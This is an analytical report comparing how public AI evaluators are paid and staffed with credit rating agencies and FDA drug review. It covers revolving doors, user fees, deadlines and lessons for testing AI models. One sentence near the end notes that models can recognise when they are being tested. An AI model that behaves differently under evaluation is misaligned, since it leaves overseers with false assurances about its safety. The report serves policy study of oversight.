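The company that issues debt usually pays for its credit rating. An agency that grades strictly can lose the customer to a more lenient rival, and an issuer can approach several agencies and use the most favourable rating, a practice known as rating shopping. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave inflated ratings to securities that banks had assembled from mortgages and other loans. The official US inquiry found that the agencies' failures were an essential part of the crisis.

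If investors paid for credit ratings, issuers would lose their hold over the agencies, but some reasons to inflate ratings would remain. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* points out that a portfolio manager who wants to take hidden risks may also prefer a generous rating. Publishing ratings may help keep agencies honest. Research described in Columbia Business School's *Inflated Private Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* found that private ratings are more inflated and less accurate than public ones.

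The issuer's fee puts pressure on the agency as a whole. The revolving door adds a separate conflict for the individual analyst, who may hope to work for a company whose debt they are rating. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who had moved to firms they rated. It used other agencies' ratings of those firms as a benchmark, because a high rating might simply reflect a healthy firm. Before the move, the analysts' ratings of their future employers rose relative to that benchmark. The inflated ratings also appeared to become less informative, judging by market measures of the firms' credit quality. The same analysts did not inflate the ratings of other firms they covered.

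Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more encouraging conclusion. Kempf linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securities backed by pools of loans, issued between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that brought such securities to market, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated. Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy by the size of the corrections that a separate team at Moody's later made to their ratings. Because some securities were harder to judge, Kempf compared analysts who rated the same type of security at the same time.

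A Moody's analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than average was 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at one of these banks, an increase of 78%. The result held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' eventual losses, which nobody at Moody's could influence.

Banks may simply have hired analysts who would have been accurate anyway. To test whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts work harder, Kempf followed the same analysts as their chances of being hired changed. Kempf used two sources of change, a jump in banks' demand for staff and the departure of colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated different kinds of security. With either one, a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by around 40%.

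Kempf also found that rating a particular bank's deal generously raised an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, although being generous in general did not help analysts get hired. This agrees with Cornaggia and colleagues, and it helps to explain why studies of the revolving door disagree. According to Kempf's 2017 draft of *The Job Rating Game*, studies of everyone who leaves tend to find that leavers did good work, while studies that look only at how people treated the firm that later hired them tend to find favouritism. One study of the second kind found that US patent examiners grant more patents to companies that later employ them.

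Both findings can be true of the same analyst, who might rate forty banks' securities carefully and one bank's generously. The draft argues that the care matters more overall, because analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank they were not rating as one they were. That argument holds for a market with many potential employers. Where only a handful of firms hire, an evaluator who tests all of them has recently judged every likely employer, so there is more reason to worry about favours.

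Kempf compares Moody's analysts with one another, so the comparison misses anything they all had in common. If the agency's need to please paying issuers led every analyst to rate mortgage securities two grades too high, the most accurate of them would still look good beside the others. Banks could therefore reward accuracy during the years when ratings as a whole were so poor. Kempf argues that the revolving door was unlikely to have been a major cause of those ratings and that regulators should give more attention to other problems, such as the way issuers pay for ratings.

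### What higher pay might change

Kempf's draft includes a simple model that shows how the pay gap itself affects an analyst's work. Let *e* be the analyst's effort, *C*(*e*) its cost to the analyst, *p*(*e*) the chance of an offer from a bank, and Δ*U* how much better off the analyst would be in the new job. The agency pays a flat salary. The analyst does best to keep working harder until

*C*′(*e*) = *p*′(*e*) × Δ*U*.

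The left side is the cost of a little more effort. The right side is the extra chance of an offer from that effort, multiplied by the value of the job. A wider pay gap makes Δ*U* larger, so the analyst works harder. But if the bank rewards generous ratings instead, a wider gap makes the analyst's ratings more generous. A rich industry creates a stronger incentive by paying more, but whether that leads to better or worse evaluation depends on what the industry hires for.

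Higher pay would therefore make evaluators less tempted to do favours and help keep experienced staff for longer. But it would also give them less reason to impress outside employers, so a public body that raised everyone's pay without rewarding good work could lose some effort. Moody's apparently did little to reward good work among the analysts Kempf studied, whose promotions bore no significant relation to their accuracy.

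deHaan and colleagues also expect that if the SEC banned staff from leaving for industry, it would have to pay more or accept weaker recruits. US law already makes some bank supervisors wait a year before working for an institution they supervised. Kempf prefers this kind of narrow rule, which stops people from joining firms they have recently judged but leaves them free to work elsewhere in the industry. It addresses the favours that both rating studies found while preserving most of the incentive to do good work.

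None of these researchers observed how the quality of oversight changes when a regulator raises its pay. They compared people inside one agency, or agencies with one another over the business cycle. Such comparisons can show whether the people who leave were lax, but not whether the whole agency is worse than it would be with better-paid staff, because the people who turned down a job there aren't in the data. The tough lawyers in deHaan and colleagues' study may still have been less able than the lawyers the SEC could not afford.

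The pay laws might allow a better test, since Congress let the banking regulators set their own pay in 1989 but the SEC only in 2002. Researchers could compare how the agencies' recruits, departures and mistakes changed around each date. Mistakes would be the hardest to count, because a missed fraud or failing bank may take years to come to light. Until someone does this, the evidence that low pay shortens public service careers remains suggestive, and the evidence that it makes oversight worse is weaker.

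## Pay and staffing at public AI evaluators

Public AI evaluators can pay well by government standards. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's staff, apart from its senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. AISI divides the pay for a technical post into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* describes the allowance as ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like. AISI also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, or about £20,000 a year on a base of £70,000, but the allowance apparently earns no pension.

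In 2026, the think tank IFP estimated what a fully staffed CAISSI would cost. It assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington in 2025. It multiplied this by 1.8, because CAISSI's parent agency spends about 80 cents on other internal costs for every dollar of salary. The result is about $350,000 per technical employee. IFP used the same salary for everyone, which it says is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff. It expects CAISSI to need special forms of appointment to pay senior researchers above the ordinary grades.

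The AI Office pays less than AISI. In 2025 it advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, though EU staff pay little tax. Someone who pays 40% tax on $195,000 keeps $117,000, so the best-paid recruits at the AI Office may take home nearly as much as those at AISI.

As of September 2025, OpenAI paid software engineers between $238,000 and $1.34 million a year and Meta paid between $212,000 and $3.7 million, according to figures from the salary-tracking site Levels cited in Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025). These figures cover software engineers in general, so research engineers may earn more. The most sought-after engineers get over $10 million, and Transformer mentions packages worth hundreds of millions. An evaluator that needs someone to build a cyber range is unlikely to be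 competing with those top offers.

### The cost of a team of twenty

| Pay assumption | Per person | Twenty people, per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, advertised range | $55,000–$120,000 | $1.1–2.4 million | Transformer |
| AISI, maximum below senior leaders | $195,000 | $3.9 million | The New York Times |
| CAISSI, salary only | $195,200 | $3.9 million | IFP |
| CAISSI, full cost | $350,000 | $7 million | IFP |
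| OpenAI, bottom of range | $238,000 | $4.8 million | Fudzilla |
| OpenAI, top of range | $1.34 million | $26.8 million | Fudzilla |
| Meta, top of range | $3.7 million | $74 million | Fudzilla |
| Extreme packages | Over $10 million | Over $200 million | Fudzilla |

Only the row for CAISSI's full cost includes offices, equipment and support staff. An engineer at the bottom of OpenAI's range earns 22% more than AISI's maximum of £145,000, and one at the top earns almost seven times that maximum. The ceiling is a bigger problem for experienced staff, because AISI can still give a junior engineer a raise but can't increase the pay of a specialist who already earns the maximum.

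At OpenAI's pay rates, a team of 20 engineers, with fifteen at the bottom of the range and five at the top, would cost an evaluator $10.3 million a year, including $6.7 million for the five senior engineers. CAISSI could not afford this, since its whole yearly allocation is $10 million. AISI could, for about 12% of its yearly funding. But AISI has over 100 technical staff, and paying a hundred of them in the same proportions would take nearly 60% of its funding before it bought any computing power. AISI could therefore match developers' pay for a few key people, if the government let it pay them several times as much as their colleagues.

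Developers also pay partly in shares, which makes the pay gap hard to measure. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Anyone who turned down Anthropic shares in 2023 to work for AISI gave up far more money than they could have predicted. Someone who turns them down today may give up much less, because the price could fall.

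### Citizenship, vetting and short contracts

Only EU citizens can work at the AI Office. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that few AI experts are European nationals, and that those in demand often move to the United States or to European AI hubs such as London and Paris rather than Brussels. The office also faces pressure to hire from all 27 member states. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, thinks this is a political preference rather than a firm rule.

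Hiring takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited people to express interest by 8 September in about 40 posts that the Commission expects to fill during 2027, so some could wait more than a year. Applicants also need a second EU language and a pass in a computer-based multiple-choice test. Those who succeed get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. The Commission can also postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short.

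A machine-learning specialist with an offer from a developer has little reason to accept these terms. Six years was also the median stay among the US bank regulators that Lucca and colleagues studied, so the initial one-year term is probably a bigger deterrent, especially for someone who would have to move a family to Brussels.

AISI has fewer such obstacles. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. By August 2025 it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, while the AI Office had just over 125 in all. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI that year. But AISI also pays more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pay from that of easier hiring.

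Security vetting is harder to avoid. The two lower levels that AISI lists usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every post needs vetting, and an American, Xander Davies, leads AISI's red team, which attacks models' safeguards. But an engineer who arrives from San Francisco may have to wait years to do the most secret work, which is one of the few things a government can offer that a developer can't.

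### Political risk in Washington

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, and then replaced him with Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Fall. But according to MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, Burns was already director, and the administration removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

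If the Post's account is right, the administration treated having worked at a developer as disqualifying. Most people who know how developers build and test their best models learned it at one of a few companies. A government that rules out former employees of whichever company it is in dispute with shrinks an already small pool of candidates, and higher pay cannot make up for that. A conflict of interest is a better reason for caution, but it can be addressed without excluding the candidate. Hogarth, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI.

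Fall resigned three months after taking the job. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISSI's parent agency, also became its acting director. In November CAISSI still had no permanent leader.

It is also unclear who controls CAISSI. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to the report cited by Reuters. Its staff have since begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which notes concerns about CAISSI's independence. An engineer who joined that spring could not have known who would be in charge six months later, or whether they would be allowed to publish their work.

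The other two bodies have had leadership gaps for less dramatic reasons. In autumn 2025 the AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. AISI had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, until August 2026, when he returned to the British intelligence agency GCHQ. His successor, Henry de Zoete, helped set up AISI, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

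### A budget that went unspent

The British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence builds software for the civil service and does not test models for dangers. But until recently it belonged to the same department as AISI, and it recruits from much the same labour market. In the financial year to March 2025, it spent £5 million of its £12 million budget, according to Fudzilla's summary of a Financial Times report. The department attributed the underspend mainly to delays in recruitment. By June the incubator had 46 of the 70 employees that ministers had promised.

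The incubator paid an average of £67,300, nearly twice the civil service median but far below what developers pay. It does not seem to have lacked applicants, since some recently advertised posts had attracted nearly 250, though it isn't clear how many were suitable. The department denied having hiring problems and said that finding the best people takes time.

The 24 missing employees would have earned about £1.6 million in a full year, less than a quarter of the £7 million left unspent. Pensions and other employment costs would not make up the difference, so delayed hiring can explain most of the underspend only if the new staff would also have spent a lot on their projects.

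An AI evaluator could easily have the same problem. In IFP's costing of CAISSI, staff and overheads make up about 85% of the budget, and the rest goes to computing power, outside contracts and grants. If CAISSI got the $84 million that IFP recommends but needed a year to hire the staff, it would have to leave most of the money unspent or give it to contractors, who may be no better at recruiting.

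### Where staff come from and where they go

AISI, CAISI and the AI Office do not seem to publish turnover rates, so the evidence is mainly individual job moves. Several people have left developers for public evaluators. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, used to work at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. Simon Möller left Google for the AI Office, which also recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

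Irving left AISI in 2026, but no developer outbid AISI. Irving's website, naml.us, gives family reasons for the move back to the San Francisco area and announces plans for a nonprofit. The nonprofit, Resolution, researches alignment, or how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Its founders include two other members of AISI's alignment team, and more AISI researchers have joined them. They say they chose not to join a developer because they want to be free to raise the alarm in public and think the companies' safety research relies on too few approaches.

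AISI still lost its chief scientist and several researchers. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and plans to raise $100–150 million at first. Its founders acknowledge that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and say they may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as other organisations. A public evaluator would therefore have to compete for staff even if developers stopped hiring. The departures may harm AISI's testing less than its alignment research, because different teams do most of the testing.

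Tom Reed, who worked mainly on testing models before release, also left AISI for nonprofits, first the think tank GovAI and later 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. None of these departures was to a developer, but that doesn't show that such departures are rare. Unlike people who found organisations or host podcasts, engineers who take better-paid jobs usually don't explain their moves in public.

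### Why people accept less pay

The New York Times reports that many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, but gives no number. Hogarth called selling his Anthropic stake an "expensive" choice but the right one. AISI's pitch to applicants includes early access to unreleased models, influence on how governments handle AI, and freedom to do research without pressure to produce something to sell.

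Irving made the case for government work in an essay, *Why I joined AISI*, and again after leaving, in 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026). In the interview, he says that working at AISI brought contact with national security officials and policymakers, and that some governments listen only to other governments. When AISI presented findings from nonprofit evaluators such as METR alongside its own, foreign officials took more notice than if the nonprofits had come alone.

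Irving also argues that developers already employ many safety researchers, so each additional one achieves less there than in a government or a nonprofit. If one researcher leaves a developer, colleagues will pick up some of the work. Irving concedes that all of them leaving at once would probably be bad. The argument seems sound for a general expert on AI safety, but it is weaker for someone whose work depends on the developer's internal systems, which an evaluator may never get to use.

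The appeal of public work depends partly on what the evaluator can do, though Bond and Glode treat it as a fixed benefit. AISI's promise of early access became less convincing when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and CAISSI cannot offer researchers much of a public reputation while it isn't publishing. An evaluator that loses access or influence may therefore have to pay more to keep the same people.

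### Service as a tour of duty

Some AISI staff describe their time there as a government "tour of duty", a limited period of public service before returning to better-paid work. Short terms may suit AI evaluation better than banking supervision, because knowledge of how developers train models goes out of date quickly. A steady flow of recruits from developers would keep an evaluator's knowledge current. An engineer may also find it easier to give up a developer's pay for two years than for an entire career.

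Short stays lose time to hiring and training. Suppose an evaluator has twenty posts, takes four months to fill each vacancy, and gets half the normal work from a recruit in the first six months. If everyone stays for two years, each post yields 21 months of full work in every 28, so the team does the work of fifteen people. It does the work of eighteen if everyone stays for six years, but only eleven if everyone stays for one. A two-year tour is therefore workable if it attracts much better people, but a one-year tour wastes nearly half the team's capacity.

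These figures leave out the knowledge that departing staff take with them, such as why earlier tests failed. The evaluator could reduce that loss by having permanent staff maintain the tests and the links with intelligence agencies, while people on tours design new attacks and interpret how models behave. The US government can already borrow staff from other agencies and outside organisations, but IFP considers this a stopgap that would not be enough even for a minimal CAISSI.

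The tours also put engineers in the same position as Kempf's rating analysts, since those who plan to return to a developer may be testing a future employer's models. The remedies used in finance would have drawbacks here. Barring recruits from testing their former employer's models would keep them away from the models they know best, and a waiting period before they can join a company they have tested may discourage applicants who expect to return to industry after two years.

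## Drug regulation, where the firm pays for the test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In the financial year to September 2024, it accepted 73 applications for new active ingredients and biological products, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. Assuming each application relied on two large trials at $20 million apiece, the trials would have cost about $2.9 billion. The agency spent $1.77 billion on all its drug review that year.

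The FDA leaves the trials to the company that wants to sell the drug, known as the sponsor, and checks the results. This makes a rich sponsor less of a problem, because much of its spending produces evidence that the FDA can use. But this only works if the FDA can refuse approval and has enough skilled staff to check the evidence.

### From the trial plan to the decision

Before giving a new drug to people, a sponsor must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the first trial. The FDA then has 30 days to block the trial. The sponsor uses early trials to find a tolerable dose and look for signs that the drug works. It then plans the larger trials that will support its application for approval. Each plan, or protocol, states who can take part, what the sponsor will compare the drug with, which outcome will count as success and how statisticians will analyse the results.

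A sponsor can ask the FDA to assess a protocol before the trial starts, and the FDA aims to answer 90% of these requests within 45 days. Agreement doesn't guarantee approval, but the FDA can't later reject an outcome measure it accepted unless an important new scientific problem emerges. The sponsor is also committed to the agreed outcomes, so it can't measure ten and present only the best one. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug tested on ten unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of appearing to affect at least one.

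The sponsor then runs the trial, usually through hospitals and contractors. In most large trials a computer assigns patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, and often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. The doctors record every medical problem patients have, whether or not they think the drug caused it.

When the trials are over, the sponsor submits an application with data on each patient, such as doses, test results, side effects and any reason for dropping out. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. The agency's own statisticians and doctors then rerun the main analyses and try others.

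Patient-level data can reveal problems that don't show up in a summary. Suppose 200 patients take a drug and 200 take a placebo. Side effects lead 50 people in the drug group to drop out, and 90 of the remaining 150 (60%) get better. Only ten people leave the placebo group, and 95 of the remaining 190 (50%) get better, so the drug seems to work. But if statisticians count everyone who dropped out as a failure, the success rates are 45% with the drug and 47.5% with the placebo.

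In 2000 a medical journal reported that the painkiller celecoxib caused fewer ulcers than two older painkillers. The article covered only the first six months of trials that had run longer. FDA reviewers had the full data, in which the advantage for serious ulcer complications largely disappeared.

Rerunning an analysis won't show whether the data are genuine, so FDA inspectors visit some trial sites and compare patients' medical records with the sponsor's data. In 2002 they visited a doctor in Alabama who had enrolled more than 400 patients in a trial of the antibiotic telithromycin. They found signs of fraud, and the doctor later went to prison. In 2004 the FDA approved the drug without relying on that trial, basing its decision partly on safety reports from countries where the drug was already on sale. In 2007, after reports of severe liver damage, it restricted the drug's use. The inspectors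 had caught the problem with the trial, but the FDA still lacked the safety evidence that a reliable trial would have provided.

Inspectors also visit the factories that will make the drug. Problems there are a leading cause of rejections and delays, even when the trial results are strong, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026).

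Finally, the FDA either approves the drug or sends the sponsor a letter listing what is wrong, and the sponsor can then do more work and try again. Preliminary figures show that 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in the year to September 2024 won approval in the first round. Sponsors drop many drugs before applying, and by the time they apply they have often had years of advice about what the agency wants to see, so those rates don't necessarily mean that the FDA is lenient.

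### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the law at the time, sponsors had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked, and they could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

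Kelsey objected that the company hadn't shown how the body absorbed thalidomide or whether long-term use was safe. Several times, the company sent more material, Kelsey found it inadequate, and the 60-day review period started again. In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months. She asked the company for evidence on nerve damage, and later for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company had no good evidence to give her and complained to her superiors.

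By the end of 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The company withdrew its American application in March 1962. Worldwide, the drug harmed more than 10,000 children.

Kelsey ran no experiments, and she did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. If the FDA had needed to prove the drug dangerous, it would have failed, because there was no proof until children had been born with defects. Kelsey only had to point out what evidence was missing, which took expertise and persistence but hardly any money. Outspending the FDA would not have changed the result unless the company had spent the money on better studies.

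The delay helped because evidence of the danger came from countries that had already approved the drug. If every regulator had waited as Kelsey did, only better tests before approval could have revealed it. Even without approval, Richardson-Merrell had given out more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and some American children were born with defects. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, sponsors have had to show through well-controlled trials that a drug works, and the FDA has had to approve a drug before it goes on sale.

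### What companies pay, and what they get for it

Demanding more evidence takes time. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, the FDA needed more than 29 months on average to review a new drug by 1992, and 70% of new medicines won approval abroad first. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which let the FDA charge drug companies fees. The fees paid for more reviewers to clear the backlog, and in return the agency agreed to performance goals, as the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* describes.

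In the financial year beginning in October 2026, a company pays the FDA $4,600,753 for a drug application that requires clinical data and half as much for one that doesn't. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five such fees per application. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists these rates and their exceptions. For example, a small business can get a waiver for its first application, and most applications for rare-disease drugs are exempt.

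In the year to September 2025, fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion that the FDA spent on drug review, or 77%, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Taxpayers covered the other $399 million. The FDA can spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review, equal to what it spent in 1997 adjusted for inflation. The minimum for 2025 was $288 million. This rule stops Congress from replacing all the public money with fees, but the minimum rises only with inflation, so the public share can shrink as the work grows.

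Companies cannot buy a favourable decision with these fees. The application fee is due on submission, whatever the FDA later decides, and all the money goes into one pool. The FDA doesn't earn more by approving more drugs. It sets a revenue target for the year and divides most of it among the products on the market, so an extra approval slightly lowers the fee for each product. But it does depend on the industry as a whole. Every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the FDA works out new goals in consultation with drug companies, patient groups and others.

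The main goals are deadlines. For drugs with new active ingredients, the FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Both periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete. A refusal counts as a decision, so the FDA can meet a deadline without approving the drug. Among applications from the year to September 2024, it decided 38 of 40 priority ones on time, and 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due.

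The U.S. Chamber of Commerce credits PDUFA with cutting the median approval time to 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. Having more reviewers should shorten approval times, but a before-and-after comparison over 30 years can't isolate the effect of the fees.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Reviewers who are short of time might approve a drug that they would otherwise have examined further. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, looked for signs of this at the FDA. No law requires the FDA to meet its review deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*, but the 2008 paper found that they had led the agency to make many of its decisions in the last weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved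 in the final two months were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later.

Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reports that the FDA rejected the conclusion and began preparing a rebuttal. The agency also found mistakes in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter acknowledged them in July 2008 but said that the FDA's own records contained errors too.

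Carpenter corrected the mistakes and added newer data. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the FDA's most severe warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of the other 226. The original figures were 14% and 3%, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, so the revision reduced the ratio between the two groups' rates from almost five to three.

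The corrected rates amount to about 13 drugs in the deadline group and 11 in the other. At the other group's lower rate, the deadline group would have had four or five. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but something other than haste could explain it. Reviewers probably take longest over the drugs they doubt most, and those drugs might have caused more trouble however long the review lasted. It would be fairer to compare the deadline group with drugs approved just after their deadlines, which were presumably also hard to judge.

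The finding is still a warning against tying an evaluator's funding to its speed. The FDA could show Congress and the industry every year that it had met its deadlines, but any harm from a rushed approval took years to appear and was hard to trace to the deadline.

### Reviewers who leave and posts that stay empty

Like financial regulators, the FDA loses staff to the companies it oversees. In a 2016 research letter in *The BMJ*, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad used LinkedIn and other public sources to trace 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. Those 15 were 27% of the 55 reviewers.

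*FDA and the Public Interest* (Mezher, 2016) reports that Bien and Prasad questioned whether reviewers with such prospects always act in the public interest. Their research found no impropriety, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*. But it could not have found much, because, unlike deHaan and colleagues' study of SEC lawyers, it did not compare the decisions of reviewers who left for industry with those of their colleagues. It shows that the move is common in one specialty, but not whether it affects reviews.

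The FDA's recent staffing troubles have more to do with the federal government. A federal hiring freeze began in January 2025, and in April the Trump administration began cutting about 3,500 jobs at the agency, though it said it would spare reviewers and inspectors. The 2026 version of the FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* gives the consequences for drug review. The hires in the table are for the 352 new posts that the current fee agreement funds.

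| Year to September | New hires under the fee agreement | Fee money spent on pay | Unspent fees at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | $918 million | $297 million |
| 2025 | 24 (82 planned) | $972 million | $414 million |
| 2026 (forecast) | 73 | $910 million | $601 million |

The forecast for 2026 implies that fees will cover 6% less in total pay. If pay per person keeps rising by 4% a year, as it did in 2025, fees will fund about a tenth fewer people. The agency's count of staff-years on drug review still rose in 2025, from 5,001 to 5,153, but it includes paid leave, so it may include people who had stopped working and were still on the payroll.

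The FDA had the money for these hires. It cites difficulty hiring as one reason it has historically not spent all the fees it collects. When the unspent balance gets too large, the law requires it to charge companies less, and the plan predicted this would happen in the year that began in October 2026. That year, the application fee did fall, by about $81,000, and the annual fee for each product fell by about $25,000. As with the British incubator that spent less than half its budget, more money would not have filled the posts.

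So far the cuts have not led to widespread delays. The FDA was meeting eight of its ten review goals for applications received in the year to September 2025, according to preliminary results. But many of those applications were still under review, and the goals don't measure how carefully the FDA reviews applications.

The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* reports that the FDA has published a proposed agreement for the following five years. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it, with less hiring. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, it would give sponsors a meeting about their factories three to six months before they apply, and comments on a drug's labelling one to two months before the deadline.

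Congress still has to pass the deal. A senior FDA official does not expect the results of the November 2026 midterm elections to interfere, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. If Congress missed the deadline, the agency would lose the source of three-quarters of its drug review money. The law lets it hold fees in reserve for such emergencies, but normally no more than 14 weeks' worth.

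### Sentinel, the FDA's own source of evidence

Even a good trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people will probably see no cases. Millions of people had taken the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, before it left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for studying approved drugs in ordinary use, which became Sentinel.

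Sentinel uses the records of health insurers and hospital systems. These organisations put their records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. To compare two drugs, FDA analysts write a program that finds patients who started taking either one and counts how many were later hospitalised for a problem such as severe bleeding. Each organisation runs the program on its own records and returns mainly totals, which the FDA combines. The agency doesn't need the drug company's cooperation or a copy of anyone's medical file.

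Soon after the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors may have been more inclined to report bleeding with a new drug than with warfarin, an older one known to cause it. The FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of the two drugs, and by late 2012 the agency had found no sign that dabigatran caused more bleeding than warfarin.

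Such comparisons are limited because insurers' records mostly show what someone billed for, and doctors choose which patients get which drug, so the groups may differ in other ways. But Sentinel is cheap compared with sponsors' trials. The FDA spent $10 million of fee money on it in the year to September 2025, including $4.5 million on developing the system and $2.4 million on analysing safety problems. The total matches CAISSI's yearly allocation. Sentinel costs so little because other organisations already collect the records for their own purposes. For AI, the developer owns most of the records of how people use its model.

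### How far the comparison with AI holds

A public evaluator could copy several of the FDA's methods. It could agree a test plan with the developer in advance, receive the full transcripts rather than just the scores, rescore them itself and inspect the computers that produced them. None of this requires the evaluator to match the developer's spending. But the FDA's spending on drug review is about 20 times AISI's entire yearly funding, and 176 times CAISI's.

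An AI evaluator would also need a meaningful outcome to agree on. In a cancer trial, the sponsor and the FDA can agree to count deaths. No one knows what score on AISI's cyber ranges would mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. For some dangers, evaluators could run something close to a drug trial. They could randomly assign novices to attempt a harmless laboratory task with or without a model's help, and decide beforehand what counts as success. But such a trial takes weeks or months, and the result applies only to the model the novices used.

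Drugs rarely change after approval, and when they do, the FDA checks the changes. In the year to September 2024 it received 1,411 requests for manufacturing changes that needed prior approval, and it aims to decide 90% of such requests within four months. AI developers replace their products faster than that. If Anthropic had submitted Claude Mythos Preview for a standard FDA-style review when it announced the model in April 2026, the decision would have been due around April 2027. By September 2026 Anthropic had already replaced it with Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.1. A regulator could require approval only for large changes, but it would have to identify them, and a little extra training can sometimes alter a model's behaviour a great deal.

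Choosing the dose in a drug trial is roughly like elicitation in a model evaluation. A trial that gives patients too little of a drug will find few side effects, just as weak elicitation will find little danger. The FDA can see the dose in the data and ask for a higher one, but an evaluator can't so easily tell from a transcript how much more a model could have done with better tools or instructions. Models, unlike drugs, can also recognise that they are being tested.

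People also misuse AI models on purpose, a problem drug regulators have some experience with. Some opioid painkiller tablets are made hard to crush or dissolve, to deter people from snorting or injecting them. The FDA asks companies that want to advertise this feature to have laboratories try to defeat it. AISI's red team does something similar with AI safeguards, but a drug company pays for the attack on its own product and has to show the regulator how hard its experts tried.

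Requiring approval only before sale would miss earlier uses of a model. Richardson-Merrell's tablets reached patients without approval because the company described their distribution as research. Similarly, a developer can use a powerful model inside its own business for months before seeking permission to sell it. Drug law now also covers experimental use, and an AI law modelled on it would have to cover internal use.

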